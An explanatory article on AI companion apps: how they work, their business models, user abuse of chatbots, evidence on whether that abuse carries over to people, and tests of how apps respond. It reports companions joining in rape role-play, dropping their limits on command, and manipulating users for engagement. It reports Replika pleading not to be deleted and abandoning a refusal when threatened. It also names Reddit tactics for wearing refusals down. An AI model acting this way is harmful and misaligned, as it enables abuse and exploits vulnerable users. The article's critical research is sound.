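# AI companion chatbots: emotional manipulation, responses to abusive role-play, and harm to vulnerable users

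## What is a companion chatbot, and how does it work?

A companion chatbot is a chatbot sold or used as a friend, partner or confidant. Unlike ChatGPT and its rivals, which exist mainly to get tasks done, it is mainly for the conversation itself. The best known are Replika, which the San Francisco company Luka released in 2017, and Character.AI, which two former Google engineers opened to the public in 2022. A user typically gives the chatbot a name and a face, or picks a ready-made character, and then talks to it about anything from a bad day at work to sex, by text or voice.

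Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, traces the app to a chatbot she built from the text messages of a friend who had died. Today's companions, like assistants such as ChatGPT, run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of writing to continue whatever text they receive. Most of what makes a companion seem like a particular person comes from the software around the model.

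### What happens to a message

Suppose a user called Dan tells his companion, Mia, that his manager shouted at him again. To Dan, this feels like texting someone who knows him. But the language model takes in a stretch of text, continues it a word or part of a word at a time, and keeps nothing from one message to the next. For Mia to seem like the same person tomorrow, the app has to send the model everything about her and Dan again. Companies rarely publish the details, and apps differ, but they usually work roughly this way.

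The app starts with the persona, the character a chatbot plays, set by written instructions that the company or the user supplies. Mia's instructions might make her 27, a bookseller, sarcastic, and in love with Dan. How much of this the user writes varies a lot. Nomi offers a series of free-text boxes, while Paradot gives each character a job, a city, an age, likes and a voice, as Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues found in *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), for which they recorded and annotated their own use of five popular apps. (Some apps use the word "persona" the other way round, for the part the user plays.)

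The app next adds memories, which are short notes about the user saved from earlier chats, such as "Dan has a sister in Leeds" or "Dan doesn't drink." The model can take in only a limited amount of text, and longer input costs more to process, so the app selects a few notes that look relevant. It then adds the most recent part of the conversation word for word, followed by Dan's new message. The model has no access to anything that has dropped out of the recent conversation and wasn't saved in the notes. Rauh and colleagues therefore recorded claims of "infinite" memory as misleading. Replika goes further and shows users a "diary" of what their companion did and thought while they were away, although the character does and thinks nothing between messages.

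The language model writes Mia's reply from this bundle of text. Its general training lets it sound like a sarcastic bookseller. Most developers then add safety training, which trains the model to decline harmful requests and to respond carefully to subjects such as suicide. Some companion companies also train for engagement, meaning how much people use the product. A refusal is a reply in which the chatbot declines to continue a scene or grant a request. The model writes refusals from the text in front of it, as it does every other reply, so refusing once doesn't guarantee that it will refuse again, and slightly different wording can bring a different answer.

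Many apps also run a moderation filter, separate software that checks messages and blocks or replaces those that break the rules. It can check both Dan's messages and Mia's replies. A refusal tends to come in Mia's voice, whereas a filter more often shows a notice from the app or keeps the message from appearing. *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (Brigham, Qin and Kohno, 2026) reports that the documentation for one app, Jupi AI, describes filters that detect and block suicidal content. The researchers typed "im depressed" into the companion apps they tried and saw no response from the apps themselves, as distinct from the characters. They deliberately left suicide and self-harm out of their script, so their test does not show how the filters handle either.

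Much companion chat is role-play, in which the user and chatbot act out a scene, often writing actions between asterisks. If Dan writes that he slumps onto the sofa, the model will probably have Mia sit down next to him. The model generates these replies the same way it does in any other chat. A threat in a story can use the same words as a real one, and the two are hard to distinguish because the model and the filter process only the text.

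### The apps on sale

Brigham and colleagues, computer security researchers at the University of Washington and Georgetown University, tried to map the whole market for companion apps. In October 2025 they searched Apple's App Store and Google's Play Store for "AI Companion", "AI Girlfriend" and "AI Boyfriend", and took up to 249 results per term from each store, which gave them 881 listings. They included apps whose store pages described a lasting character with a recognisable identity, free-form conversation, and replies from generative AI instead of a script. Two researchers independently coded about a tenth of the listings and resolved their disagreements, and one of them coded the rest. The team then dropped apps whose characters mainly do a job, such as a tattoo designer or a dating coach, and merged the duplicate listings for 70 apps that appeared in both stores, which left 489 apps.

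The coding relied on descriptions and pictures, so the 489 apps are those that advertise companionship, and some may not deliver it. The team chose 30 of them to examine more closely: the ten with the most reviews, ten at random from the rest of the most-reviewed tenth, and ten at random from everything below. In December 2025, one researcher used each app from sign-up to account deletion, sending the same nine messages to each. Two thirds of this sample come from the most-reviewed tenth of the market, so the counts below describe popular apps better than obscure ones. The researchers warn against treating these counts as rates for the whole market.

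On 16 of the 30 apps in the sample, including Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, users could create characters and publish them for others to talk to. These apps resemble a fan-fiction site or a social network as much as a relationship. Nine of them ranked popular characters or their creators on leaderboards, and seven let users follow one another. On 13 others, including Replika and EVA AI, the characters users made stayed private. Apps of this second type are commonly called "single-companion apps". The name fits Replika, which allows only one companion, but EVA AI lets users create several, though it still markets the idea of a personal partner. The remaining app worked too badly to classify.

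The apps' wording follows the same split. Platforms of user-made characters mostly call them "characters", while seven of the eight apps that used "girlfriend", "boyfriend" or "friend" belonged to the private group. Brigham and colleagues suspect that the two types carry different risks. Private companions may lead users to disclose more sensitive information, and shared characters may take scenes in directions the user did not expect, such as into more violence. They offer this as a question for later research. Responsibility also differs, because on a platform of user-made characters a stranger may have written the persona, while the company supplies the model and the filter.

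Companies build general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini for many tasks, but some people also use them for company. Brigham and colleagues excluded these assistants from their sample because they lack a persistent social character and because users probably approach them with other expectations. The two categories can overlap, though. The sample included Grok, an assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, because its iPhone version had a "companions" feature.

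Companion apps mostly promise love and constant availability. EVA AI greeted users with "Ready to create the love of your life?", an app called ChatReal advertised "AI that feels real, because it cares", and another offered "24/7 companionship". AI Girlfriend Spicy Chat presented itself as better than human dating with the line "Never get ghosted again". Some marketing also makes health claims. Rauh and colleagues quote Replika's store description as promising to improve "mental well-being". Replika was the only one of the 30 apps with an in-app warning that the companion cannot give medical advice.

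Only 14 of the 30 apps displayed any disclaimer reminding users that the companion is an AI. Nine of those put it at the top of the chat, where new messages soon pushed it out of sight, and only two kept it visible throughout.

### How the apps earn money

Most apps let people chat for free and charge for extras. Character.AI made most of its revenue from a $9.99 monthly subscription for features such as voice calls, according to *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, in the trade publication PYMNTS. In 2025, the company expected to reach $50 million in annualised revenue by the end of the year. On 19 of the 30 apps that Brigham and colleagues tried, users could pay for better chat, such as unlimited messages.

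Some companion apps charge for intimacy. Replika has offered a "friend" for free and reserved "partner" and "spouse" for paying users. Five of the 30 apps sold explicitly "spicy" or "NSFW" chat, and seven let users dress their companion, mostly for a fee. On some apps, users reach new levels of "intimacy" by spending more time in the app.

The apps also offer in-app purchases. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined had their own currency, which makes real prices harder to see and tends to leave users with a small unspent balance. The currency buys clothes for the character, or more and better generated pictures. In Linky it also buys random draws of collectable cards, which the researchers class as gambling. Some sales pitches directly use the user's relationship with the companion. EVA AI presented advertisements for its premium subscription as if the companion had written them.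 Paradot told a user that it was creating memories, then showed a pitch to upgrade when the user clicked to see them.

Advertising brings in money from people who never subscribe. HiWaifu played a full-screen video ad every time the user opened a chat. Six of the 30 apps gave users in-app currency for watching ads, and three gave it for staying in the app. Anna AI Sweetheart, for example, gave one "gem" for every five minutes.

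Whether a company gains from longer conversations depends on how it makes money. A subscriber who talks all night pays the same as one who talks for ten minutes but costs the company more, because every reply uses computing power. A subscription business needs retention, the share of users who are still using the product after a given time. A business that sells advertisements or charges by the message can gain from each extra hour of use, but it also loses income when users leave for good.

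Popular companion chatbots are not always profitable. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company's own filings describe a business that could not have sustained itself even without the legal costs. *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (PYMNTS, 2026) points to computing bills that rise with every conversation.

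The app has stayed online. On December 2, 2026, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a newly formed buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million and would keep it running. The sale still needed court approval, with a hearing set for December 7 and 8. The sale excludes the accounts of users under 18.

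### How many people use them

The number of companion apps has grown quickly. Rauh and colleagues cite counts of 16 active apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025. The October 2025 count of 489 used a different method, so comparing it with the July count does not show how much the market grew.

User figures are harder to compare. Replika passed 40 million users in 2025, but that total has built up since 2017 and may not reflect how many people still use the app. Character.AI's 20 million monthly users in February 2025 are a better measure of activity. State attorneys general say the company, now bankrupt, holds the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Some of those accounts were presumably abandoned long ago. None of these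 figures includes people who use an assistant such as ChatGPT for company, and that group could easily be larger. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. If 2% of them used it as a companion, that would be 24 million people, more than Character.AI's monthly users in February 2025.

The most specific figures for teenagers come from a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, which Rauh and colleagues also cite. Of those surveyed, 72% had used an AI "companion" at least once and 52% were regular users. Only 33% had used one for social purposes such as friendship, emotional support, role-play or romance, which suggests many of the other users were curious or wanted something other than a relationship.

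Newer surveys cover younger children but count general chatbots and companions together. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) draws on a nationally representative sample of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, surveyed for the nonprofit Common Sense Media. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, including more than a third of the 9-year-olds, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Chatterjee's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the share was nearly three quarters by age 13, and that most children say they turn to chatbots for homework and also when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious. These totals count a child who asks ChatGPT about fractions the same as one who confides in a Character.AI boyfriend, so they give only an upper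 limit on companion use among the young.

Many companion chatbot apps are rated for adults but do little to check users' ages. Of the 30 apps that Brigham and colleagues tried, 24 were rated for adults in the app stores. Five of those 24 never asked the user's age, and many of the others accepted whatever age the user entered.

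## Why do people act out violence and control with chatbots, and does it carry over to people?

*Men Are Creating AI Girlfriends and Then Verbally Abusing Them* (Bardhan, 2022), published on the technology site Futurism, described a trend among some Replika users of creating a romantic partner in the app, abusing it, and posting the conversation on Reddit. One man said he berated his chatbot for hours, every time "she" tried to speak up. Another user routinely insulted the chatbot one day and apologised the next. A third threatened to uninstall the app and reported that "she begged me not to". A day later, *Men are creating AI girlfriends, verbally abusing them, and bragging about it* (Taylor, 2022), published in Fortune, described a man who pretended to hit his companion and pull her hair, then went back to beg her forgiveness.

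These reports show that some people abused their chatbots, but not how many. Moderators deleted the worst posts, and other users presumably never posted theirs, so the forum could understate the abuse. It could also overstate it, since people tend to share whatever will get a reaction. Bardhan noted that most of the posted Replika conversations were affectionate, and that some users were horrified on the chatbots' behalf. The researchers Bardhan interviewed said that a chatbot cannot be harmed, so the worry is about the users and the people they live with.

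### How common it is

The best numbers come from Character.AI, whose users have a large public forum and whose characters are mostly public too. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, collected 22,374 posts and comments from that forum, written between October 2022 and March 2025. They used an OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, to label what each one revealed about the writer's reasons for using the app. One label was "violence play", which they define as simulating combat or abuse in order to feel powerful. The model applied it to 1,254 posts, or 5.6%. (The paper also gives a figure of 15%, but that leaves out the posts that fitted none of the study's themes.)

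The 5.6% is a share of posts, and it may be too high. When the researchers checked the model on 400 posts, it assigned 134 motive labels, while they had assigned 86. The category also mixes abuse with ordinary fantasy fighting, which is quite different from berating a girlfriend for hours. In the paper's example, a villain smirks down at the user's character, who turns his blood into dishwasher liquid.

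In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) studied the characters instead of the users. They gathered the descriptions of 5.76 million Character.AI characters and analysed two English-language samples, the 1,468 most popular and 1,000 picked at random. They found violence or abuse in 22% of the popular descriptions and 12% of the random ones. Both figures include characters who hit the user and characters with a violent trait or job, such as a murderer who has a crush on the user.

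Where the descriptions contained violence, the character was more often violent towards the user than the other way round, so that 22% is not the share of users who abuse chatbots. The descriptions also show only what a character's creator wanted. Users may do something else with the character, such as asking a mafia boss for help with homework. The popularity figures do suggest that people chat with violent characters, since the typical character in the popular sample had exchanged nearly 29 million messages with users.

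Neither study counts conversations. Counting them would require a representative sample of private chats, which the companies hold. Violent role-play is clearly a regular part of what people do on Character.AI, but nobody outside the companies can yet say how much of it resembles the Replika reports.

### Why people do it

Much of the violence and control in chatbot role-play is romance fiction. In "dark romance", a popular genre, a dangerous man falls for the heroine, and the danger is a large part of the appeal. Kieserman and colleagues found the same plots on Character.AI. Of the popular characters, 63% had an actual or potential intimate relationship with the user, 26% involved an imbalance of power, and 8% belonged to the mafia or another criminal gang. The character usually had more power, as the user's boss, captor or school bully. In one description, a man hates and abuses the user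 until the user finds a way to make him fall in love. The user plays the victim in such a story but also writes half of it, and can edit or delete any reply they dislike.

Other users want to win, including the dishwasher-liquid user and perhaps some of the men in the 2022 reports. Olivia Gambelin, an AI ethics consultant, argued in Jezebel's *People Are Creating Sexbot Girlfriends and Treating Them as Punching Bags* (2022) that practising abuse on a feminine chatbot that cannot hold the user to account creates a feeling of power. But people can want control without wanting to hurt anyone. According to New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams*, half of Replika's users are women, drawn by "safe relationships they can control". For someone with a violent ex-partner, control might mean being able to end the conversation.

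Some people are testing what the software will write. One Character.AI user quoted by Ma and colleagues tried to make a character mutilate someone and found that the app would not generate a reply. Threatening to delete Replika could be the same kind of test, or it could be a real attempt to intimidate the chatbot. Users who post the result also have an audience.

The most worrying possibility is that some users are rehearsing abuse. Bardhan pointed out that the routine of insults followed by apologies closely resembles the cycle in many violent relationships, but none of the reports establishes how these users treated their partners. People who have been hurt also use chatbots to rehearse. One Reddit user said they replayed situations that had triggered mental health episodes, because nobody could get hurt and they could practise responding better.

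A transcript rarely shows which of these motives a user has, because a novelist, a bored teenager and a man who hits his wife could all write the same slap into a role-play.

### The case that it carries over

Suppose Dan, whose manager keeps shouting at him, starts shouting at his companion chatbot, Mia. Critics of companion apps have described several ways in which his evenings with Mia could make things worse for his human girlfriend.

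Shannon Vallor, a professor of AI ethics at the University of Edinburgh, stresses the role of habit. In a 2023 interview with Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, she said that users can make their companions more submissive, which is "arguably an invitation to abuse". Dan gets used to speaking to Mia with contempt, and the habit then "leaks" into how he speaks to his girlfriend without his deciding that it should.

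Hera Hussain, founder of Chayn, a nonprofit that tackles gender-based violence, emphasised reinforcement in the same article. People tend to repeat behaviour that brings a reward and no penalty. If Dan is already inclined to be abusive, Mia gives him a place to be more abusive, and his behaviour may escalate. A human partner might leave or tell a friend, but Mia will still be available the next morning and will probably greet him warmly. Gambelin told Bardhan that a passive reply to abuse, or none, encourages the user to carry on.

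Tara Hunter, then acting head of Full Stop Australia, which supports people affected by domestic and sexual violence, was more concerned with what users come to expect. She told Guardian Australia in 2023 that a perfect partner whom the user controls is frightening, because the belief that men can control women is already one of the drivers of violence against women. Her concern would apply even if Dan never insulted Mia, because he could still get used to a girlfriend who is always available and never has plans of her own.

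These arguments lead to different predictions. If Vallor is right, anyone who abuses a chatbot often enough should show the effect. Hussain's argument concerns people who are already likely to be abusive, so a study of ordinary users could find no average effect even if a few of them became more dangerous. Hunter's applies even to polite users. None of the three really applies to the fan of mafia romances who plays the victim, although one could worry about what she learns to tolerate.

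All three drew on their expertise, and none cited a study of companion users. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) uses the phrase "risk of depravity" for the general worry that treating AI inhumanely makes people inhumane, and rightly presents it as a hypothesis to test. Caroline Sinders, an expert on AI and abuse, told Jezebel that it was too early to say whether Replika normalised abusive behaviour.

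### Fiction, catharsis and a company survey

One reply is that people can tell fiction from life. Sinders defended sexual role-play with chatbots as a safe way to explore, comparing it to erotic fan fiction, but distinguished it from using a bot solely to practise abuse. Science Focus' *Robots are already with us* makes the familiar comparison with violent video games, saying that playing Grand Theft Auto does not lead to running people over in the car park at work. Taylor described research as mixed on whether such games make players more violent or less empathetic.

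The comparison with video games works fairly well for mafia romances, which have plots and characters and which users mostly treat as stories, but it works badly for the Replika reports. Dan types an insult to Mia just as he would text it to a girlfriend, whereas a player who shoots someone in a game only presses a button. He also writes the insult himself, and the app presents Mia as his partner, who remembers him the next day. So even if video games turned out to be harmless, that would not show that abusing a companion chatbot is harmless.

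Another reply is catharsis, the idea that people can get rid of anger by venting it on a chatbot. Kuyda, Replika's founder, told Jezebel that "a safe space where you can take out your anger" might be beneficial, because users would then not behave that way in life. An ethics essay from the Prindle Institute suggests that without a chatbot to vent at, some users might turn on a partner or relative instead. One Reddit user whom Taylor quoted thought that private abuse could lead to abuse of real people, but also that abusing a chatbot was infinitely better than abusing a human.

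The evidence is mostly against catharsis. Studies have found that venting does not reduce later aggression and can increase it. Guingrich and Graziano (2024) review this research in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* and distinguish two possible effects. "Relief" means that doing something to an AI makes a person less likely to do it to people, and "practice" means that it makes them more likely to. They conclude that the evidence better supports practice. In a study of 18 families with voice assistants, children who gave commands in an aggressive tone often used that tone with friends and family too. One parent said their son had started shouting when ignored, apparently because shouting worked on Google's assistant.

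This evidence casts doubt on Kuyda's hope, but it doesn't establish the opposite for companion chatbots. The venting studies did not involve them. The family study relied on interviews and recordings, and a small child giving orders to a speaker is very different from an adult abusing a virtual girlfriend. Guingrich and Graziano go too far when they write that bullying a chatbot would only increase aggression towards other people.

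In response to critics, EVA AI told Guardian Australia that it regularly surveys its loyal users and that 92% of users have no difficulty communicating with real people after using the app. Even if every respondent was honest, the survey results cannot settle whether violence and control towards chatbots carry over to people.

The 92% figure comes from loyal users, so it leaves out anyone who quit because the app was damaging their relationship. Asking users whether they have difficulty communicating is also a poor way to detect control. A controlling man may have no difficulty communicating with his girlfriend even though she has difficulty with him, and nobody surveyed her. There is no comparison with how the same users got on with people before they downloaded the app, or with how similar people get on without it. An overall percentage can also hide a small group. If one user in twenty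 had become more controlling, the company could still truthfully report 92%. For the same reasons, the other 8% are not evidence of harm.

### What experiments have found

The experiments closest to this question test whether ordinary interactions with a machine change how people treat the next human. In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024), participants spent two and a half minutes writing a funny caption with GPT-4. Half believed their partner was an AI, and half believed it was a person called Alex. Participants then rated a caption by "Taylor", supposedly another participant.

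People who thought they had worked with an AI were more demanding towards it, though no less polite, and they gave Taylor lower marks. The effect appeared in both experiments, which had 1,261 participants in total, but it was small. A randomly chosen person from the AI group would give a lower mark than one from the other group roughly 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the partner made no difference. No group worked alone, so it is unclear whether talking to an AI made people harsher or talking to "Alex" made them kinder.

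Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do well if both cooperate, but each can do better by defecting while the other cooperates. Across two experiments, 4,171 Americans played ten rounds against a computer program, which the researchers described to some as a bot and to others as a person. Everyone then played with a new partner who was human. In the first experiment, the odds of cooperating with the new partner were about half as high for people who thought they had just played a bot as for those who thought they had played a person.

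The program's behaviour also mattered. For some participants it always cooperated, much like a companion who never objects. People exploited it more than they exploited an equally generous partner they believed was human. Yet they later cooperated more with the new person than did participants whose first partner had chosen at random. This gives some reason to doubt that a compliant partner teaches people to exploit the next one, although a game lasting a few minutes is limited evidence about a relationship.

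In both experiments, believing that the partner was a machine had an effect. Guingrich and Graziano instead theorize that behavior carries over more when people see a humanlike mind in the AI, because they then draw on the same mental habits that they use with people. This fits an experiment they cite, in which people who had watched a robot dance were more willing to condone inhumane treatment of service workers than people who had watched it move objects. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes the wider project, which ran five main experiments with humanoid robots and customer service chatbots. The researchers' explanation is that seeing machines as more human can lower people's idea of what a human is.

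Both mechanisms could be real, but they would affect different users. Someone who regards Mia as a program to boss around is like the people writing captions with an AI. Guingrich and Graziano should worry most about a user who is in love with her and abuses her anyway.

Only one of these experiments used a companion app. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 adults either chatted with Replika or played word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in social health or in reported effects on their relationships. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger, mostly positive effects on their dealings with family and friends, but people who like a chatbot may also be inclined to describe its effects favorably.

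This is mildly reassuring about ordinary use, but it provides little evidence about abuse, because participants chatted however they liked and reported their own outcomes. If chatting with Replika made one user in fifty more abusive, that would be one or two of the 78 people who finished in the Replika group, and the study would almost certainly have missed it.

None of these experiments asked anyone to abuse a chatbot, and most measured effects within minutes. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the carry-over of habits from AI to people "norm leakage". They acknowledge that nobody knows how long it lasts or how large it is outside the laboratory. They add that some users may practise patience or empathy with AI, so the carry-over need not be bad. A more direct study would follow people who already abuse their companion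 chatbots, compare them with similar people who don't, and also question their partners.

Until someone does that, it is reasonable to think that abusing a chatbot is more likely to feed the habit than to relieve it, and that the effect on most people is small. A serious effect on a few people who are already inclined to abuse is quite possible. How the chatbot responds may matter a good deal for them. Some of Harrell and Traeger's participants faced a program that played "tit for tat", cooperating when they did and defecting after they defected. In the first experiment, the odds of cooperating with the next human were about three times as high after this program as after a partner that chose at random, and about twice as high after a partner that always cooperated. The margins of error overlap, so pushing back may not have worked better than giving in, but it didn't make people treat the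 next person worse.

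## What do Replika, EVA AI and similar apps do when a user is violent or controlling?

Several testers have posed as violent or controlling users to see how companion apps respond. Most of the apps went along with at least part of what the testers asked. Replika refused violent scenes at first but later stopped refusing. Each tester held only a few conversations per app and published a selection of the replies, so the tests don't show how often the apps respond this way.

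*Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a British report on chatbots and violence against women and girls, distinguishes four types of abuse. Abuse is "chatbot-driven" when the chatbot starts it, for example by sending unwanted sexual messages, and "chatbot-enabled" when the chatbot helps a user abuse someone else, for example with advice on stalking. It is "chatbot-simulated" when the user and the chatbot act out an abusive scene, and "chatbot-normalising" when the chatbot agrees with misogynistic statements or makes light of violence. Violence towards a companion mostly falls under the simulated and normalising types. The report counts role-play as abuse on the grounds that it can desensitise users and let them rehearse abuse, though no study of companion users has established this.

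### Violent role-play

The best-known tests are by Laura Bates, the British writer who founded the Everyday Sexism Project. In her ELLE article *How A Week Spent Making Friends With AI Bots Was Scarier Than...*, Bates (2025) describes trying Replika, Kindroid, EVA AI, Nomi, Chai and other apps. For several weeks she chatted with the characters about work, films and recipes, and also tried to start sexual and violent scenes. Most of the characters joined in the sex at once, and one, Scarlett, readily agreed to act out a rape. When Bates told another, Roxy, that women should be seen and not heard, Roxy offered to be "a good, submissive girlfriend". The exception was Ally, her Replika companion, who refused the violent scene.

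The article identifies the app for only two characters, Ally on Replika and Peyton on Nomi. Scarlett was probably on EVA AI. According to a summary of Bates's book, *The New Age of Sexism*, on the study-guide site SuperSummary, EVA AI's chatbot plays along with violent scenarios but ends the chat when Bates questions the app's ethics. Scarlett likewise accepted the rape scene, but when Bates asked whether men who used the app would expect real women to be always available, she replied, "We should end this chat now." More than one app may behave this way, so the similarity isn't proof. Peyton began a sexual encounter even though the app was on its friendship setting, but the article describes no violent scene on Nomi.

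Bates made a stronger claim to British MPs on 18 June 2025, according to the Women and Equalities Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). She said that "almost all" of the apps immediately joined in sexually violent role-play and stopped only when she asked about the effect on real women. This fits Scarlett's response, but Ally objected to the violence itself. Neither account gives results for each app, so it is hard to know how many apps "almost all" covers.

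Some platforms offer users abusive scenarios. McGlynn and colleagues found rape among the role-play options on Character.AI, and domestic abuse suggested as a standard category on Chub AI. Character.AI's published rules forbid pornography, sexual harassment and graphic, realistic depictions of serious violence, but they don't explicitly forbid rape as part of a story. The company doesn't say in its public documents whether it trains the model to leave an abusive scene. Its rules also make users solely responsible for the content they submit, although the model writes part of each scene.

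A chatbot can refuse more consistently than this. The law clinic of Sciences Po, a French university, tested three chatbots with BEUC, the European consumer organisation, between December 2025 and January 2026. One was My AI, the chatbot built into Snapchat. Sciences Po and BEUC found that it refused to take part in violent stories, and that repeated requests for forbidden content made little difference. It also sometimes broke off abruptly when the user was in distress. The tester was posing as a minor, and Snapchat has given My AI much less freedom to play a character than a typical companion has. A company that sells romance and role-play to adults would have to give up part of its product to copy this approach.

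### Replika's refusals

Replika's developers gave its model extra training on selected examples about sexism, violence and abuse, according to McGlynn and colleagues. The company said this taught the model to "stand up for itself more" and not to condone violence, and that it "worked reasonably well in short contexts". The two outside tests of Replika fit the company's description quite closely.

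Ally told Bates to slow down when she made a sexual advance, and threatened to end the conversation when she tried to start a violent scene. This impressed Bates until she asked an unrelated question and Ally immediately became friendly again. She worries that an abusive man would learn that his behaviour has no consequences. In 2023, Replika was planning a "Relationship Bond" tool that would penalise users for mistreating their companion, but no such penalty seems to have affected Bates's chat with Ally.

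*Misogyny in the metaverse* (Bailey, 2025), a New Statesman review of Bates's book, describes how Bates used Replika while posing as a man called Davey. When the chatbot, Ally, refused to engage with Davey's abuse, he threatened to delete the app. Ally begged him not to and added, "I'll reconsider my previous decision."

Bailey's explanation is that the app prioritizes keeping users online over protecting against abuse. Replika may instead tend to plead whenever a user talks about leaving. Bates got a similar plea on a different Replika account while posing as a lonely teenage boy who had not been violent but wanted to delete the app and spend more time with real people. If that is the explanation, Davey's threat triggered a plea that overrode the refusal, without the app weighing the refusal against the risk of losing a customer. Either way, Davey's threat worked. But Replika only agreed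 to reconsider, which is less than joining in, and the exchange Bailey quotes ends before any violent scene.

The Sciences Po and BEUC test lasted much longer. One tester played "Mark", a man looking for a girlfriend, in sessions of about half an hour over six weeks, without a fixed script. Early on, Mark's Replika companion rejected explicit violence and stressed consent. When he began to describe kidnapping or hurting people as a prank or a fantasy, it tried at first to dissuade him. Over time it raised fewer concerns and became more involved, and eventually it made suggestions of its own.

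The summary of that study credits Replika with "strong guardrails", which is fair for some subjects but could easily mislead. Replika stopped at once when a tester brought a minor into a sexual conversation, and it sent helpline numbers when a user confirmed having suicidal thoughts. However, the detailed findings describe its reactions to violence as "inconsistent and context-dependent". Replika may still have been the most careful of the companion apps anyone tested, but a user who kept going for a few weeks could get past its objections.

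Some users work hard to get past chatbots' refusals. Bates found Reddit threads full of workarounds, including advice to start vaguely, compliment the chatbot, and use explicit words only after it has used them. *The Partner Who Cannot Refuse* (2026), a set of tests by Diverting Hate, a nonprofit that works against online radicalisation, adds that some users would rather break down a chatbot that resists than use one that already allows violent scenes, because overcoming the refusal is part of the appeal. Companies still have reason to keep refusals, which presumably put off many less determined users. But these findings suggest that a refusal that users can wear down could be worse than no refusal for those who most enjoy overcoming it.

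### Control without violence

In 2023, EVA AI's slogan was "Control it all the way you want to". That year the company told Guardian Australia that it had guardrails to avoid subjects such as domestic violence and paedophilia. When the newspaper asked whether the app encouraged controlling behaviour, the company said that its users wanted to try being dominant.

The slogan is compatible with the guardrails because people can control a partner without hitting them. McGlynn and colleagues explain that in England and Wales, controlling or coercive behaviour towards a partner is a crime even without physical force. Suppose Dan tells his companion, Mia, that she may not see her friends and must ask before she goes out. A filter for domestic violence would probably let this through, and an app with EVA AI's slogan would be delivering what it advertised. The violent scenes that SuperSummary describes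 are harder to reconcile with the guardrails. Perhaps the guardrails covered discussion of domestic violence but missed it in role-play, or had changed by the time Bates tried the app.

EVA AI's advertising is now gentler. TechRadar's *When AI dating goes wrong* (2026) says the app encourages people to practise their dating skills and "feel seen", and reports that the company is hiring an "AI companionship therapist" who could charge $200 a session. About 80% of the app's users are men. In a company survey of 1,000 adults with AI partners, 68% said that an argument with their AI affected the rest of their day. Users would have little to argue about if their companions always obeyed, so they may have less control in chats than companion advertising suggests.

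Diverting Hate did the most direct test of how companion apps respond to a controlling user. Its researchers ran four scenarios with a male user on Character.AI, Kindroid and CrushOn.AI, sending 102 prompts over twelve conversations. In one scenario, the user gave his companion eight commands in a row, telling it that it had no personality, opinions or limits except the ones he set.

The CrushOn.AI and Character.AI companions agreed to every command. CrushOn.AI's did so in increasingly sexual language, and Character.AI's said it had "no boundaries or limits". Only Kindroid's companion resisted. It told the user "I'm not yours to own" and called his demand that it replace all discomfort with curiosity "dangerous".

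Diverting Hate concludes that two of the three chatbots will abandon their limits on command, but its test doesn't quite show that. A character can say it has no limits even though the model would still refuse a particular request or a moderation filter would block it. To check, the researchers would have had to follow the eight commands with a request the app normally refuses, and they don't report doing so. The test does show that a controlling user sees a partner who agrees to have no will of her own. The domestic violence campaigner Tara Hunter fears what such users will come to expect from women. If she is right, the character's words may do harm even if the app would still block the request.

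In another scenario, the user asked his companion to become "Jess", a real woman who had turned him down. CrushOn.AI's companion did so immediately. By the second prompt it was writing sexually explicit messages as Jess, and it claimed that she had secretly wanted him all along. Character.AI's companion took three prompts to adopt the role fully and then blamed the rejection on Jess's own insecurity. Kindroid's companion reminded the user that it wasn't Jess and asked whether he had done something to make her feel that way. But when he asked directly whether Jess had been wrong to reject him, it said yes.

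This is a different kind of control. The user can't make the real woman change her mind, so he gets the software to write a version of her who does. The user's approach also mattered a lot with Kindroid, whose companion stood up to a man giving orders but gave in to a man who was hurt. In the scenario about a lonely user, which involved no threats or commands, the companion ended up calling his relationships with real people a "charade".

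### Agreeing with the user about women

A chatbot can also support violence outside role-play, by agreeing with a user who defends it. McGlynn and colleagues cite reports of Replika endorsing statements that legitimise violence against women. They argue that such agreement carries more weight from a companion than from a search engine, because it seems to come from someone the user trusts.

Cases like these may be out of date. A research review screened more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 on chatbots and violence against women and girls. Six of the 12 covered Replika alone, nine used data from 2023 or earlier, and five were peer-reviewed. Replika has since moved entirely to its own AI models, so today's users may be talking to quite different software.

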